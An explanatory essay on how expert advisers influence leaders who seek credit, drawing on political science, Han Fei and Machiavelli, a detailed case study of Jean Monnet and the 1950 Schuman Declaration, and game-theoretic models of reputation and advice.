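# How expert advisers gain influence with leaders who want credit for decisions

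## Advice, decisions and who gets the credit

Ministers, mayors and chief executives regularly decide questions they could not have worked out for themselves, so they rely on advisers, who recommend decisions but have no authority to make them. The leader makes the decision, answers for it, and usually wants the credit, meaning public recognition for having caused a good decision or result. An old piece of advice holds that experts have more influence with such leaders when they keep their own role hidden. Political scientists have studied this arrangement mostly in legislatures and ministries. It also matters in companies that develop AI, where the staff who study a model's risks advise the executives who decide whether to release it.

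One person can give the advice, another can make the decision, and a third can get the credit. Suppose a hydrologist on a county's staff calculates that the levee will not hold against the next big flood, and recommends raising it by a metre. The county executive agrees and finds eleven million dollars for the work. Two years later a state senator cuts the ribbon, the local paper prints her photograph, and most residents who think about it believe that she got the levee built, though nobody has lied to them.

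It also shows why credit is poor evidence of influence. To find out whether the hydrologist mattered, someone would have to look at her memo, what the executive had planned before he read it, and the budget. Neither the photograph nor a speech by the executive promising a higher levee would settle the question. Adoption means that the leader decides as the adviser recommended and commits resources, and many announcements do not lead to adoption.

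### Credit and blame

The standard definition of credit claiming comes from Mayhew's *Congress*, first published in 1974. Mayhew assumed that members of the United States Congress want above all to win re-election and asked what they do to achieve it. His answer was that they advertise their names, take positions and claim credit. He defined claiming credit as acting so that people who matter politically believe one is "personally responsible" for getting the government to do something they want. A voter or an interest group that believes this has a reason to keep the member in office. The belief need not be true, and Mayhew thought a congressman might well get credit for a dam he had nothing to do with building.

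He also thought the method works best for small favours that look discretionary, such as a local grant or a missing pension cheque, where one member could plausibly have helped. It mostly fails on large matters. An audience has good reason to disbelieve a member who says he is responsible for the highway programme, because many colleagues supported it too and the audience does not know enough about how Congress works to judge his claim. Small expert audiences are better able to judge. In the 1960s the postal unions watched the committees that handled postal workers' pay closely enough to know who had done what, and they rewarded helpful members of Congress with money and volunteers.

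Some of this applies only to legislatures. Mayhew remarked that if there were one congressman instead of 535, that person would get the credit and blame for whatever the government did. Mayors and chief executives are much closer to that position, so they can expect people to believe them when they claim credit for a large decision, but they also find it harder to disown one.

It is less clear how much leaders gain from claiming credit. *Credit Claiming and Accountability* (2025), a working paper from the Center for Effective Lawmaking, found that legislators who claim credit more often are more effective, and that survey respondents believe the claims and respond well to them. But few of the claims seem to reach the public. Leaders may therefore want credit much more than they benefit from it, but advisers still have to deal with that desire.

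Blame avoidance is a leader's effort not to look responsible for a bad or unpopular result. In *The Politics of Blame Avoidance*, Weaver (1986) argued that it is a stronger motive than claiming credit, because voters are more sensitive to real or potential losses than to gains. Politicians trying to avoid blame keep awkward questions off the agenda, blame someone else, leave the decision to others, or back a popular position once it is gaining support.

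A leader who expects praise for a decision has a reason to keep the expert in the background, while one who expects criticism may want to publicize the expert's role so that the expert shares the blame. Weaver's argument is based on how voters react, so it may not fully apply to company executives, who answer to boards and investors.

### The public service bargain

Custom settles who gets the credit when permanent officials advise politicians. In 1973 Bernard Schaffer described the relationship between British civil servants and politicians as a bargain, very little of which was written down. Officials gave up their public profile and some of their political rights, and served whichever government the voters had chosen. In return they got secure and honourable careers. By convention, ministers also heard their advice in private, and took the praise when a policy worked and the blame when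 it did not.

Hood (2000), in *Paradoxes of public-sector managerialism, old public management and public service bargains*, widened the idea. He defines a public service bargain as any explicit or implicit understanding between senior public servants and other political actors about the servants' duties and entitlements regarding responsibility, autonomy and political identity. The British version is one of several. Under the Basic Law of 1949, German officials owe their loyalty to the constitution and not to the government of the day, which makes them more like trustees than agents. American party appointees keep a public political identity, act as confidants, and leave office when the party or person who appointed them does. City managers in the United States get room to make their own decisions, and in exchange must take direct responsibility for their errors.

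A council that visibly delegates to a city manager can blame him when rubbish goes uncollected, but it can't as easily claim credit when collections run on time. Hood, borrowing from the political scientist Morris Fiorina, describes the choice to delegate as a trade-off between "blame shift and credit slippage". Schaffer's civil servants are near the other end of this trade-off, where the minister keeps the credit but has nobody else to blame.

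To explain why a politician would accept such a bargain, Hood compares how hard each bargain makes it to have a policy outlast the government that made it, how much liability politicians bear when something unexpected happens, and how hard it is to keep officials under control. He concludes that the British bargain is better for politicians than its rivals only if officials are easy to control, which they are only where politicians and officials trust each other and think alike. According to the accounts he draws on, by the 1970s many politicians working under some version of this bargain believed that their officials had cheated and were pursuing their own agendas.

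Both parties can cheat on the bargain. An official who leaks takes back some of the public voice he gave up. A minister who names the official behind a failure passes on blame he had agreed to take, usually to someone with no formal right of reply. Hood and Lodge's 2006 book on the subject, *The politics of public service bargains*, lists blame in its subtitle alongside reward, competency and loyalty.

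### What leaders want experts for

A leader can ask for advice without meaning to follow it. *The Political Uses of Expert Knowledge*, Boswell's 2009 study of immigration policy, reports that the British civil service was spending about £1.4 billion a year on policy research in the early 2000s. Yet in many fields governments kept adopting policies far from what the research recommended, even when they had commissioned it themselves. Electoral pressure, a shortage of time, or research too abstract to use can explain why a ministry ignores a finding, but not why it commissions more research.

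Boswell argues that organisations use expertise in three ways. The first, instrumental use, is to choose a course of action. The second is substantiating, in which an organisation has already taken a position and wants expert authority behind it, preferably at the expense of a rival's. The third is legitimizing, in which an organisation consults experts to show that it is competent to hold its budget and powers, more or less regardless of what they say. Carol Weiss had already written in 1979 about research as ammunition for people who have made up their minds, and about "enlightenment", in which research gradually changes how officials see a problem. Boswell counts enlightenment as instrumental use because it eventually influences policy.

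The hydrologist's memo could serve any of the three purposes. The executive might read it to learn how high the levee should be. He might have already settled on a metre because that was what the budget allowed, and want an expert to support that choice. Or he might be under attack for neglecting flood defence and need to show that a hydrologist is advising him.

An outsider may be able to tell these uses apart by watching what an organisation publicises. Boswell (2008), in *The Political Functions of Expert Knowledge*, reasoned that an organisation using knowledge to improve its decisions should care little whether anyone notices. One that wants legitimacy will advertise its experts widely, and one that wants support for a position will publicise only the research that helps. She applied the scheme to the European Commission's directorate for justice and immigration matters, which was somewhat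 removed from the effects of its own policies and had to justify its role by showing expertise. She says she chose a case where symbolic use was likely, as a first test of plausibility, so the indicators are still closer to hypotheses than findings.

If they are roughly right, an adviser whose minister keeps putting her on platforms has some reason to wonder how the minister is using her expertise. An adviser who is kept out of public view cannot conclude that her advice is shaping decisions, because ministries also keep quiet about advice they reject.

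### Han Fei and Machiavelli on counsel

Courtiers had these problems long before elections. Han Fei, who died in 233 BC, came from the small Chinese state of Han. He stuttered badly, and the king ignored his repeated letters of warning, so he wrote a book instead. In Suaveg's *Han Feizi*, an online translation, the chapter on the difficulties of persuasion opens with the claim that the hard part is understanding the mind of the person one is addressing, so that the argument fits what that person already wants. Han Fei did not think the difficulty lay in knowledge, eloquence or the courage to speak, which an expert would expect to matter.

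One danger on Han Fei's list for an adviser is knowing that the ruler has got hold of a good plan and wants to pass it off as his own achievement. In a chapter on the way of the ruler, Han Fei recommends that the ruler take the credit for successes and the ministers take the blame for errors, so that the ruler's name never suffers. This arrangement was worse for ministers than the one Schaffer's civil servants had.

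The adviser could not protect himself by choosing the right manner either. In the translation excerpted in ICAR's *Difficulties in the way of persuasion*, Han Fei complains that the ruler thinks an adviser unwise if he speaks simply, cowardly if he leaves out the details, and rustic and arrogant if he uses wide illustrations. Being a favourite was no safer. Mi Tzu-hsia, a favourite of the ruler of Wei, once rode in the ruler's coach by pretending he had an order to, and once gave the ruler the rest of a peach he had bitten into. The ruler admired him for both acts, but treated them as offences once Mi's looks had faded, although the deeds "had themselves never changed", in the words of ICAR's text. In Suaveg's version of a later passage, an adviser can argue frankly in safety only after long companionship, when the ruler's favour runs deep. By the traditional account, Han Fei never reached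 that point and died in a prison of the king of Qin, who had admired his writing.

Machiavelli wrote about the same relationship from the prince's side in chapter 23 of *The Prince* (around 1513), which is about avoiding flatterers. He argues that a prince who lets everybody tell him the truth loses their respect, so he should choose a few wise men and let only them speak freely, and only on what he asks about. But he should ask them about everything, then decide alone and stick to his decision. His counterexample is the Emperor Maximilian, who consulted nobody and then gave way as soon as the people around him discovered his plans and objected.

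Machiavelli then rejects the suspicion that a prince with a reputation for prudence owes it to his advisers. He argues that a prince who is not wise himself will get conflicting advice and be unable to reconcile it, so good advice, wherever it comes from, must arise from the prince's own prudence. This is about half right. A leader who finds the right people, questions them properly and picks the right answer has done real work and deserves some credit, but didn't necessarily have the idea. Jean Monnet, the French official behind the European coal and steel plan of 1950, gave a kinder reason for leaving leaders the credit, which was that they run the risks. Machiavelli does allow one exception, a weak prince who puts himself entirely in the hands of one very prudent man, but he doubts that this can last because the adviser would soon take the state from him. That warning gives a prince a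 motive to keep any adviser from looking indispensable.

### Discretion, anonymity and deception

Some ways of keeping an adviser out of sight are more honest than others. Discretion means not seeking attention. A discreet hydrologist turns down interviews about the levee, but the county will still name her if a reporter asks who recommended it. Anonymity goes further because somebody withholds the name, as when the county publishes the memo as "staff advice" and declines to say which staff. In either case the advice may remain unattributed, meaning that the public or the wider organisation never learns whose it was. Deception means giving a false account of who advised, as when the executive says he worked out the levee's height himself or the county puts a more agreeable engineer's name on the memo.

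Whether an adviser's anonymity becomes deception often depends on what the leader says in public. If an adviser suggested raising a levee, the leader can truthfully say "I decided to raise the levee", but "Nobody suggested this to me" would be false. Leaders often claim credit by making the true statement and letting the audience infer the false one, which falls uncomfortably between honesty and deception.

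Han Fei's position on this is open to interpretation. *Being Worthy of Persuasion* (2014), a paper on political communication in his writings, argues against the usual comparison with Plato's "noble lie" and reads him as permitting secrecy and deception only under specific moral and political conditions. But Han Fei was writing for a court, where only the ruler had a claim to know who had advised what. A modern minister also answers to a parliament, and sometimes to a judge or an auditor, who may need to know what the experts told him and when.

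Discretion doesn't harm that record, and neither does anonymity, provided that someone keeps the adviser's name on file and will give it to those entitled to ask. A false account corrupts the record and may also hurt the adviser. If the executive had built only half of the recommended metre and attributed the figure to another engineer, and the river had then come over the top, the hydrologist would have struggled to show that she had asked for more.

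## A full case: Jean Monnet and the Schuman Declaration of 1950

On 9 May 1950 Robert Schuman, the French foreign minister, proposed that France and West Germany put all their coal and steel production under a common High Authority, in an organisation that other European countries could join. Six countries agreed to do so after a year of negotiations, and the European Union now treats the speech as its beginning. The proposal came from Jean Monnet, who ran the French economic planning commission and had no responsibility for foreign policy. This report covers the case in full because so many of the people involved, including some who thought the plan was a mistake, later wrote down their memories or gave interviews.

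Monnet was a brandy merchant's son from Cognac who left school at sixteen, sold the family's brandy abroad, and later became an international banker. He never stood for election. In September 1914, unknown and not yet thirty, he talked his way into a meeting with the prime minister, René Viviani, and told him that France and Britain should pool their shipping. For the next forty years, he kept going directly to the most powerful person he could reach.

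### Monnet's view of credit

In a passage of his memoirs quoted in Sustrik's essay *Jean Monnet*, Monnet writes that reaching the men at the top takes a long time, but explaining to them how to get out of their present difficulties takes very little. When the critical moment comes and they have no ideas, they gratefully accept an adviser's, on condition that they can present them as their own. "These men, after all, take the risks," he writes; "they need the kudos."

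Quoting only the last sentence leaves out most of the argument. Monnet expects a leader to take the idea when the leader is in trouble and has nothing better, and when the adviser already has access to the leader. Giving up the credit comes last, and it achieves little without those conditions.

He also seems to have thought the arrangement was fair. As Monnet (1976) tells it in *Mémoires*, once Schuman agreed, the idea passed into politics and became the business of people in power, with its "dangerous responsibility". Only people in government had the privilege of deciding what was in the general interest. Monnet did not have it, so he had to help exercise it through somebody else, and he writes that he had to look for a man who had the power and would have the courage to use it. This arrangement is close to the bargain between British ministers and their officials, except that those officials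 served whichever minister they were given.

### April and May 1950

Schuman had until 10 May 1950 to define a common policy towards Germany. The American secretary of state, Dean Acheson, had left the task to him in September 1949, with the agreement of the British foreign secretary, Ernest Bevin, and the three were to meet again in London on that date. By then German steel output had reached the ceiling set under the occupation, and France alone opposed raising it. According to *The 30 days that shook Europe* (Fontaine, 1975), an account by an aide of Monnet's who witnessed the announcement, the British and Americans would have lifted the heaviest controls if Paris had nothing constructive to suggest. Schuman was asking his visitors what he should do.

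Monnet spent part of April walking in the Alps and writing notes. Over the weekend of 16 April he produced a first draft with Étienne Hirsch, his closest colleague, and Paul Reuter, a law professor who advised the foreign ministry and had happened to visit the planning commission. Pierre Uri, an economist on Monnet's staff, later tightened the economics. They went through nine drafts in three weeks. Much of the work concerned how far the new authority could bind governments. The third draft made its decisions compulsory, the sixth said only that governments accepted them, and the eighth made them binding again because Monnet would not give way.

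Around the time drafting began, Monnet told Bernard Clappier, the head of Schuman's private office, that he had some ideas about Germany. Clappier said that Schuman badly wanted an initiative for London and that nobody could advise him on one. Monnet expected a call, but none came. On Friday 28 April he concluded that Schuman was not interested and sent the text to Georges Bidault, the prime minister, to whom he reported directly. His covering letter asked for a meeting the next day.

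Moments after the envelope had gone, Clappier got in touch and apologised for his silence. Monnet showed him the text. Clappier took a copy straight to the Gare de l'Est, where Schuman was about to leave for his usual solitary weekend in the country near Metz. He found Schuman in his carriage and asked him to read the text because it was important.

Schuman made up his mind about the plan over a weekend, and Clappier met his returning train on Monday 1 May. In Monnet's version, Schuman said as soon as he got off that he had read the plan and would back it. According to the Schuman Centre, he talked only about the weather on the drive to the ministry until Clappier asked him outright.

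Bidault never gave Monnet the meeting. On Wednesday 3 May, after a cabinet at which Schuman had hinted at a coming French initiative, Bidault summoned Monnet. He was furious, and was holding a copy of the proposal that Schuman had just shown him. He said he would have liked to be the first to know. Monnet replied that he had written to him on Friday. The letter turned up on Bidault's desk or, according to Fontaine, in a drawer. Bidault insisted in his memoirs that he had read it. Monnet says he believes him, although he wrote a few lines earlier that Bidault had not taken the time.

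At three in the afternoon on Saturday 6 May, Monnet marked the text as final. He took it to Schuman and the justice minister, René Mayer, who was won over immediately and asked for a sentence about developing Africa. A copy went to René Pleven, the minister for overseas territories. Monnet counts nine people who knew the secret at this point: himself, Schuman, Clappier, Mayer, Pleven, Hirsch, Uri, Reuter and Robert Marjolin, a colleague from wartime Algiers. He leaves out Bidault, who had the paper in his hand on Wednesday. According to *The United States and the Schuman Plan* (1996), a revised version had also gone to Bidault on the 4th.

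On the Sunday, the group told Alexandre Parodi, the foreign ministry's most senior official, about the plan. This informed the ministry and also bound it to silence. Acheson was passing through Paris that day on his way to London, and Schuman thought it would be dishonest to discuss Germany with him while hiding the plan. When Acheson heard about it, he suspected a giant steel cartel. Monnet had to calm him down, and afterwards asked Uri to write a note explaining how the plan differed from a cartel.

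Pleven and Mayer got the next cabinet meeting brought forward from Wednesday to Tuesday 9 May, so that Schuman could leave for London with the government's approval. Schuman outlined the plan briefly and did not invite a debate, though most of his colleagues were hearing of it for the first time. An envoy carried a letter to the West German chancellor, Konrad Adenauer, who replied that he accepted wholeheartedly. (CVCE's *Interview with Bernard Clappier* (1985) dates the disclosure to Adenauer to the day before the declaration.) That afternoon Schuman added an opening paragraph in his own hand about France having acted for peace. At six he read the text to more than a hundred journalists at the foreign ministry, while Monnet mingled with the press in the same room.

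The French government had now adopted a principle but had worked out very little else. When the British questioned Schuman in London about the details, he knew only the three pages he had read out, so he sent for Monnet, Hirsch and Uri. France required any country joining the talks to accept that the High Authority's decisions would be binding, so that nobody could bargain the principle away later. Britain refused, while Italy and the Benelux countries accepted. Monnet then led the French delegation, carrying out his own advice with little supervision. Uri later recalled that the government never gave them any instructions about the negotiation, apart from one problem, though he went on to qualify the claim.

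During those weeks, the group kept the proposal secret from people who might have stopped it, chiefly diplomats, but also the coal and steel companies and the departments that oversaw them. This secrecy was separate from Monnet's willingness to give up the credit. The plan did not carry his name, but his part in it was barely hidden. People were soon talking about "the rue de Martignac coup", after the street where the planning commission had its offices, and in 1952 he became the first president of the High Authority.

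The secrecy is harder to defend than the credit. Schuman could truthfully say that the French government was making a proposal, but Fontaine, who admired him, admits that he played down its significance to the cabinet in the morning and had to play it up for journalists in the evening. Those ministers would share responsibility for a decision he had told them little about.

### Why Schuman said yes and Bidault did not reply

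The same text went to two leaders on the same day. Few cases in political history come closer to an experiment, though this one is still far from a controlled one.

Schuman needed something to take to London, while Bidault was busy with his own plan for a High Atlantic Council. The head of Schuman's office also gave him the text and told him it mattered, just before Schuman spent two days alone. Bidault got it in an envelope through his chief of staff. Familiarity probably doesn't explain the difference, because Monnet had been writing to both men for years. The Fondation Jean Monnet pour l'Europe lists among his papers a secret memorandum to Bidault from July 1947 and a letter to Schuman from April 1948, when Schuman was prime minister.

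Uri gave a less flattering explanation in a 1980 interview, which *The United States and the Schuman Plan* cites. He said Clappier saw that Schuman had achieved little of note so far and could soon be out of office, because the cabinet was close to collapse and the next one might not include him. In Uri's account, the plan would either ruin Schuman or save him. This is a harsh verdict on a former prime minister, given by one of Monnet's own men thirty years after the event. But it gives Schuman a reason to want the credit, which Fontaine's portrait of a shy man who found fine phrases painful does not suggest.

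Bidault cared about credit too, since he complained that he had not been told first, so the wish for credit does not distinguish him very well from Schuman. Bidault lacked a use for the plan that weekend, and perhaps someone to put it in front of him. Neither account shows which mattered more. He also had little time, because Schuman had agreed by Monday. Nobody can tell what Bidault would have done by Thursday, and Monnet called questions of that kind the most sterile exercise there is.

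Bidault then backed the plan in the decisive cabinet meeting, although Schuman would get the credit. Kaiser and Leucht (2008), in *Informal Politics of Integration*, explain this by Bidault's earlier commitments. From 1947 he met secretly with Adenauer and other leading Christian democrats from several countries in what became known as the Geneva Circle, where he argued strongly for uniting a core of Europe without Britain. He had misgivings about how much power the plan took from governments, but he already wanted something like it. Leaders who share a plan's aim may support it even when someone else will get the credit.

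### How much of it was Monnet's doing?

Chira‐Pascanut (2014), in *Discreet Players*, attributes political leaders' acceptance of such a bold idea to Monnet's method of persuasion, which he had refined over many years, and to a close network of influential friends on both sides of the Atlantic who also put pressure on policy-makers. These friends included Acheson and John McCloy, the American high commissioner in Germany. Monaco (2020), in *Transatlantic Brokers*, reports that Monnet telephoned and telegraphed McCloy from the Alps, where Monnet was supposedly thinking alone.

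The Americans mattered even more once the negotiations began. Monnet needed McCloy's help to get German steel companies to give up the coal mines they owned. Kaiser and Leucht describe a working group around the American embassy in Paris that helped draft the treaty's rules against cartels. The French delegation then submitted these rules as its own proposals, so Monnet, now famous for giving uncredited advice, was also receiving it.

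Monnet's friends ran American policy in Europe. If Chira-Pascanut is right, an adviser who copies Monnet's modesty without having such friends should expect much less influence than Monnet had with Schuman.

Other historians doubt that Monnet's part was so large, because the idea was already circulating. Iordache (2026), in *Jean Monnet*, points out that neither European unification nor a coal and steel pool was his idea alone. Fontaine concedes that people had been discussing industrial consortiums for months, and that this helps explain why the cabinet did not object. Monnet had described a European coal and steel authority to *Fortune* magazine in 1944. In March 1950 Adenauer twice proposed a complete union of France and Germany, including their economies and parliaments, and Paris dismissed the proposals. Germany was in no position to make them. His failure supports the case for Monnet's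 influence a little, since it shows that a similar idea could fail when it came from the wrong person.

American pressure is a stronger objection. Iordache writes that the United States was pressing France to find a federal kind of solution for Western Europe. Monaco quotes the historian Thomas Schwartz, who concluded that Monnet's actions conformed to Washington's interests and not to those of Paris. *The United States and the Schuman Plan* argues that the coal and steel community can be considered the product of a bargain between West Germany and America. On this view, Monnet wrote the French version of an arrangement the Americans would have got anyway, although without him it might not have included an authority that could bind governments.

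Alan Milward, an economic historian, explained the community mainly by its member states' economic interests. Kaiser and Leucht think his account pays too little attention to ideas, and they also reject the story of a palace coup by a tiny group of officials with Schuman as their figurehead. Christian democrats were in government in all six countries. They had spent three years building trust in private meetings, so Adenauer had some reason to believe Schuman's offer. They found Monnet far too technocratic, but they worked with him.

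In a 1978 review of Monnet's memoirs, The New York Review of Books remarked that "memorialists rarely minimize their own contributions" and gave examples. Monnet presented his post-war modernisation plan for France as a leap in the dark, without mentioning that his commission had taken over studies of investment priorities made under the Vichy government. The Belgian statesman Paul-Henri Spaak gave the Dutch foreign minister, J. W. Beyen, rather than Monnet, the main credit for the renewed push towards a common market in 1955.

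According to *Who Wrote the Memoirs of Jean Monnet?* (2016), Monnet could not write his memoirs himself, and his aide François Fontaine became the central figure in producing them. So the two fullest accounts of April and May 1950, Fontaine's article and Monnet's memoirs, are largely the work of the same man, a year apart. Even so, they disagree about the drawer and the date of a cabinet meeting. Where they agree, the second adds very little evidence to the first.

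Other evidence also supports Monnet's authorship. His letter of 28 April and his memorandum of 3 May survive and are in print. Two French diplomats who had no reason to exaggerate his importance also wrote about him. René Massigli, the ambassador in London, strongly criticized the plan but described Monnet's gentle stubbornness and power to persuade. Armand Bérard, who was serving in Germany, wrote in an entry for 12 June 1950 that Monnet already had a draft treaty and had probably shown it only to Schuman.

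I take it as well established that Monnet and his colleagues wrote the proposal, and that he and Clappier got it to Schuman in time for the London meeting. It is much less certain whether Western Europe would have ended up with a similar community without him. American policy and the Christian democrats made it likely that some French offer to Germany would be welcome, and Monnet influenced what France offered and when.

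### Two failures

Monnet had persuaded leaders to adopt even bolder plans, and they came to nothing. In June 1940, with France close to surrender, he convinced Winston Churchill, Charles de Gaulle and the French prime minister, Paul Reynaud, to support a complete union of Britain and France, against the instincts of all three. The declaration would have given citizens of each country citizenship of the other and put all their forces under a single war cabinet. On 16 June someone in London dictated the text by telephone to the French side, who asked whether Churchill himself had approved it. Churchill took the receiver and proposed a meeting the next day at Concarneau, in Brittany. It never took place, and France signed an armistice with Germany on 22 June.

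Churchill could hardly have given more as a leader that day. But the plan needed a French government willing to keep fighting, and he could not provide one. Even though the plan failed, credit for it is disputed. Some British historians give the British diplomat Sir Robert Vansittart a larger role in it than Monnet did.

The European Defence Community is the more useful comparison, because Monnet followed the same method as in May 1950. The Korean War broke out a few weeks after Schuman's speech, and many people feared a similar attack on West Germany. Strong pressure to rearm the Germans alarmed their neighbours. Monnet proposed a common European army, so that the first soldier armed in Germany would be a European one. He again left the plan to a politician, this time Pleven, who had known the secret in May, and it became known as the Pleven Plan.

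The governments negotiated a treaty, but the French parliament rejected it in 1954. By then the Korean War was over. Sustrik's explanation is that the crisis that had made leaders willing to accept the plan passed before the treaty could be ratified. That is probably part of the reason. An army is also much more central to national sovereignty than coal is, and de Gaulle fought the plan fiercely. Pleven was no longer prime minister, so his successors would have been risking their own political support for a plan with his name on it.

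That November, the day after his 66th birthday, Monnet announced that he would resign as president of the coal and steel community. Time's *Exit the Supranationalist* reported that Monnet, once known as "Mr. Europe," no longer felt at home in the changed atmosphere.

### Drawing conclusions from one case

The Schuman Declaration shows that an adviser can shape a major decision without any formal responsibility for the subject, and within a fortnight of a deadline. But we cannot infer from it how often this works. Historians study the case because it succeeded, and most advisers whose proposals are ignored do not publish long memoirs. Including Monnet's failures helps a little, although he had access to leaders such as Churchill that most advisers lack.

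Monnet did eventually receive credit. The European Union's official leaflet *Jean Monnet* calls him the main inspiration behind the declaration. Drafts and letters survived, his friends wrote books, and he lived long enough to tell his side of the story. An adviser without those advantages may give up the credit permanently.

The case is weakest as evidence for the claim it usually illustrates, that leaders accept advice because they can pass it off as their own. Schuman and Bidault both received the text with the chance to take credit for it, but only Schuman took it up that weekend, so that chance cannot explain the difference. The French government had also accepted Monnet's earlier programme for rebuilding French industry and carried it out as the Monnet Plan. Monnet may still have been right that Schuman needed the credit, but nobody offered Schuman the coal and steel plan with Monnet's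 name on it, so we cannot know whether he would have turned it down.

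## Judging whether a leader's wish for credit will help or block advice

For an adviser choosing between a Schuman and a Bidault, whether a leader's wish for credit will help or hinder her depends a good deal on what he wants credit for. A county executive who wants thanks for a levee that held has good reason to use his hydrologist's figures. If he wants people to admire his judgement, the same figures can be a nuisance, because following the county expert's advice doesn't show that he understands floods.

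### Levy's model of a leader who wants to look able

Levy (2004), in *Anti-herding and strategic consultation*, analysed leaders of the second sort. Such a leader must choose an action without knowing which one is right. He has some information of his own and knows how reliable it is. Onlookers don't know that, and he wants them to think it very reliable. They revise their opinion of him by comparing his choice with what most people expect the right answer to be and, if he took advice openly, with what his adviser recommended. He cares about their opinion and about whether the decision turns out well.

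An able leader sometimes has better information than his adviser and is right to overrule her. Overruling an adviser therefore looks like a sign of ability, so less able leaders do it too. As a result, leaders contradict public information, including other people's recommendations, more often than their own information justifies, which Levy calls "anti-herding".

Some leaders in the model consult nobody, even though getting advice takes no money or effort, because then they can't have borrowed the answer. When leaders do consult advisers, the advisers have a reason to slant their reports, even if they care only about getting the right decision, because they expect the leader to lean away from whatever they recommend. The hydrologist might describe a strong case as overwhelming to make up for the executive's resistance. Once he suspects this, he can't take her reports at face value, and he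 learns less from them.

An earlier version of the work, *Strategic Consultation in the Presence of Career Concerns* (2000), reached these results without assuming that leader and adviser compete for wages or a future job. Such rivalry probably makes matters worse. In *Garbling an evaluation to retain an advantage*, Andina-Díaz and García-Martínez (2023) modelled two competing experts with unequal reputations. They found that the one with the stronger reputation may contradict her own information and the other's decision to prevent a proper comparison between them. A minister with a famous adviser might be tempted to do the same, though the model covers two experts, not a leader and a subordinate.

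### An example with invented numbers

The numbers in this example are invented to show how the temptation works and how large it might be. Suppose a county must either raise its levee or widen the river channel, and each is equally likely to be the right choice. The hydrologist picks the right one 70% of the time. Half of all county executives are able and would pick it 90% of the time on their own. The other half are weak and would pick it 60% of the time. The hydrologist's mistakes are independent of the executive's. Each executive knows whether he is able or weak, but voters don't.

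Suppose first that the hydrologist's recommendation is public, and that voters expect every executive to act on the best information he has. An able executive should follow his own opinion, because he is right in 79% of his disagreements with the hydrologist. A weak executive should defer to her, because she is right in 61% of theirs. So only able executives overrule her, and they do so 34% of the time. A voter who sees an executive overrule her is certain that he is able. If he follows her, the voter thinks there is about a 40% chance that he is able, because 66% of able executives and all weak ones follow her too (0.66 divided by 1.66).

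A weak executive can work this out too. He could appear able by acting on his own opinion whenever it differs from his adviser's, but his decisions would then be right only 60% of the time instead of 70%.

Now suppose the recommendation is private, and voters see only the executive's decision and how it turns out. Able executives are right 90% of the time, and weak ones who follow the hydrologist are right 70% of the time. After a right decision, voters put the chance that the executive is able at about 56% (0.9 divided by 1.6), and after a wrong one at 25% (0.1 divided by 0.4). Since voters can't compare the decision with the recommendation, a weak executive can look able only by being right, so he does best to follow the hydrologist.

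| What voters see | What happened | Chance, in voters' eyes, that the executive is able |
|---|---|---|
| The recommendation and the decision | He overruled the hydrologist | 100% |
| The recommendation and the decision | He followed the hydrologist | about 40% |
| The decision and its result | The decision was right | about 56% |
| The decision and its result | The decision was wrong | 25% |

The first two rows overstate the temptation, because voters who know that weak executives bluff will stop treating defiance as proof of ability. A weak executive who cared only about his reputation would overrule the hydrologist in about 74% of their disagreements. At that rate, defying her and agreeing with her impress voters equally, and he is right about 63% of the time. If he cared equally about his reputation and being right, he would overrule her in about 38% of disagreements and be right 66%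 of the time. If he cared only a third as much about his reputation as about being right, he would never overrule her. If voters saw the result as well as the recommendation, the 38% would fall only to about 35%.

The hydrologist's recommendation has to stay private, but voters can know that she exists. The figures for private advice already assume that voters expect the executive to have advisers. If voters wrongly believed that weak executives decided alone, a right decision would raise the chance to 60% instead of 56%, and a wrong one would lower it to 20% instead of 25%. This mistaken belief would suit a weak executive slightly better on average, but he should follow the hydrologist in either case.

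Privacy may also help advisers to be honest. In *Secret Sequential Advice*, Bag and Sharma (2016) studied two experts who each want to look competent, with the second advising after hearing the first. Hiding who recommended what led to decisions at least as good as disclosing it, partly because the second expert could sometimes sway the decision away from the first's recommendation, but only under secrecy. Citizens may still have a right to know what the experts recommended.

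### When everyone can guess the advice

Keeping advice confidential does little to stop leaders from rejecting it to look able if everybody knows what the adviser always recommends. *Transparency and Policymaking with Endogenous Information Provision* (Li, 2022) models a politician advised by a lobbyist who wants the same outcome whatever the facts are. Able politicians already know the right answer, while weak ones depend on the lobbyist for information. The public never sees the lobbyist's recommendation but knows what he wants. Since weak politicians follow his advice and able ones sometimes don't, a politician who acts against the lobbyist's wishes seems more likely to be able. This tempts weak politicians to reject his advice too.

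The lobbyist can overcome this only with better evidence. Suppose his option starts with a 30% chance of being right, half of politicians are able, and a politician gives equal weight to her reputation and to being right. If she cared only about being right, she would go along once the evidence raised that chance to 50%. Because she also cares about her reputation, the chance must reach about 52% under Li's equations if the public will later learn whether she was right. If the public will never learn, the same reasoning gives about 60%, because she can then gain from defying him even when he was right.

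Li counts this as a benefit to the public, which gets better-informed decisions from a politician who wants to look clever. The benefit depends on the public knowing what the lobbyist wants. If the public doesn't know, it may guess wrongly which option the lobbyist dislikes, and a reputation-conscious politician may then need less evidence than before.

Some expert advisers have well-known opinions, though most are not lobbyists. A hydrologist who has recommended a higher levee in each of her last nine memos may need a stronger case in the tenth, even if the executive never shows that memo to anyone.

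### Leaders who agree too readily

Levy's result depends on the leader knowing how able he is. Avery and Chevalier (1999), in *Herding over the career*, found that managers with no private information about their own ability follow the herd, while managers with enough of it go against the herd too often. One possible reason for the herding appears in the invented county, where an able executive's own opinion matches the hydrologist's 66% of the time and a weak one's only 54%. People with good information tend to reach the same answer, so if every executive acted on his own opinion, agreement with her would be a mild sign of ability. An executive who doesn't know how well he understands rivers may therefore agree with her to be safe.

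Prat (2005), in *The Wrong Kind of Transparency*, also found conformity. When people can observe an expert's actions as well as their results, the expert has a reason to ignore useful private information and do what they would expect an able person to do. Those expectations presumably vary between audiences. An executive who wants to look able has more reason to listen to the hydrologist if voters think competent executives listen to engineers, and less if voters admire mavericks.

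Some leaders would rather be known for getting things done than for knowing things. In *Managers as Administrators*, Dasgupta and Sarafidis (2005) modelled administrators who all understand the organisation's problem perfectly but differ in how well they carry out a complex reorganisation. Trivial changes don't require this skill, so making them reveals nothing about an administrator's ability. Suppose everyone expected administrators to reorganise only when the problem called for it. A skilled administrator would welcome a complex problem as a chance to prove himself, but an unskilled one would prefer to avoid reorganising, so they would not both do what the organisation needed. Unless administrators randomise, they all take the same action whatever the problem is.

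Dasgupta and Sarafidis suggest that, in practice, such people may be too fond of grandiose projects or too reluctant to try appropriate new ones. A leader of this kind may already accept his adviser's diagnosis, so she gains little by proving it correct. He needs to believe he can carry out the proposal without embarrassing himself. The hydrologist might do better to bring a contractor's schedule than a second flood model.

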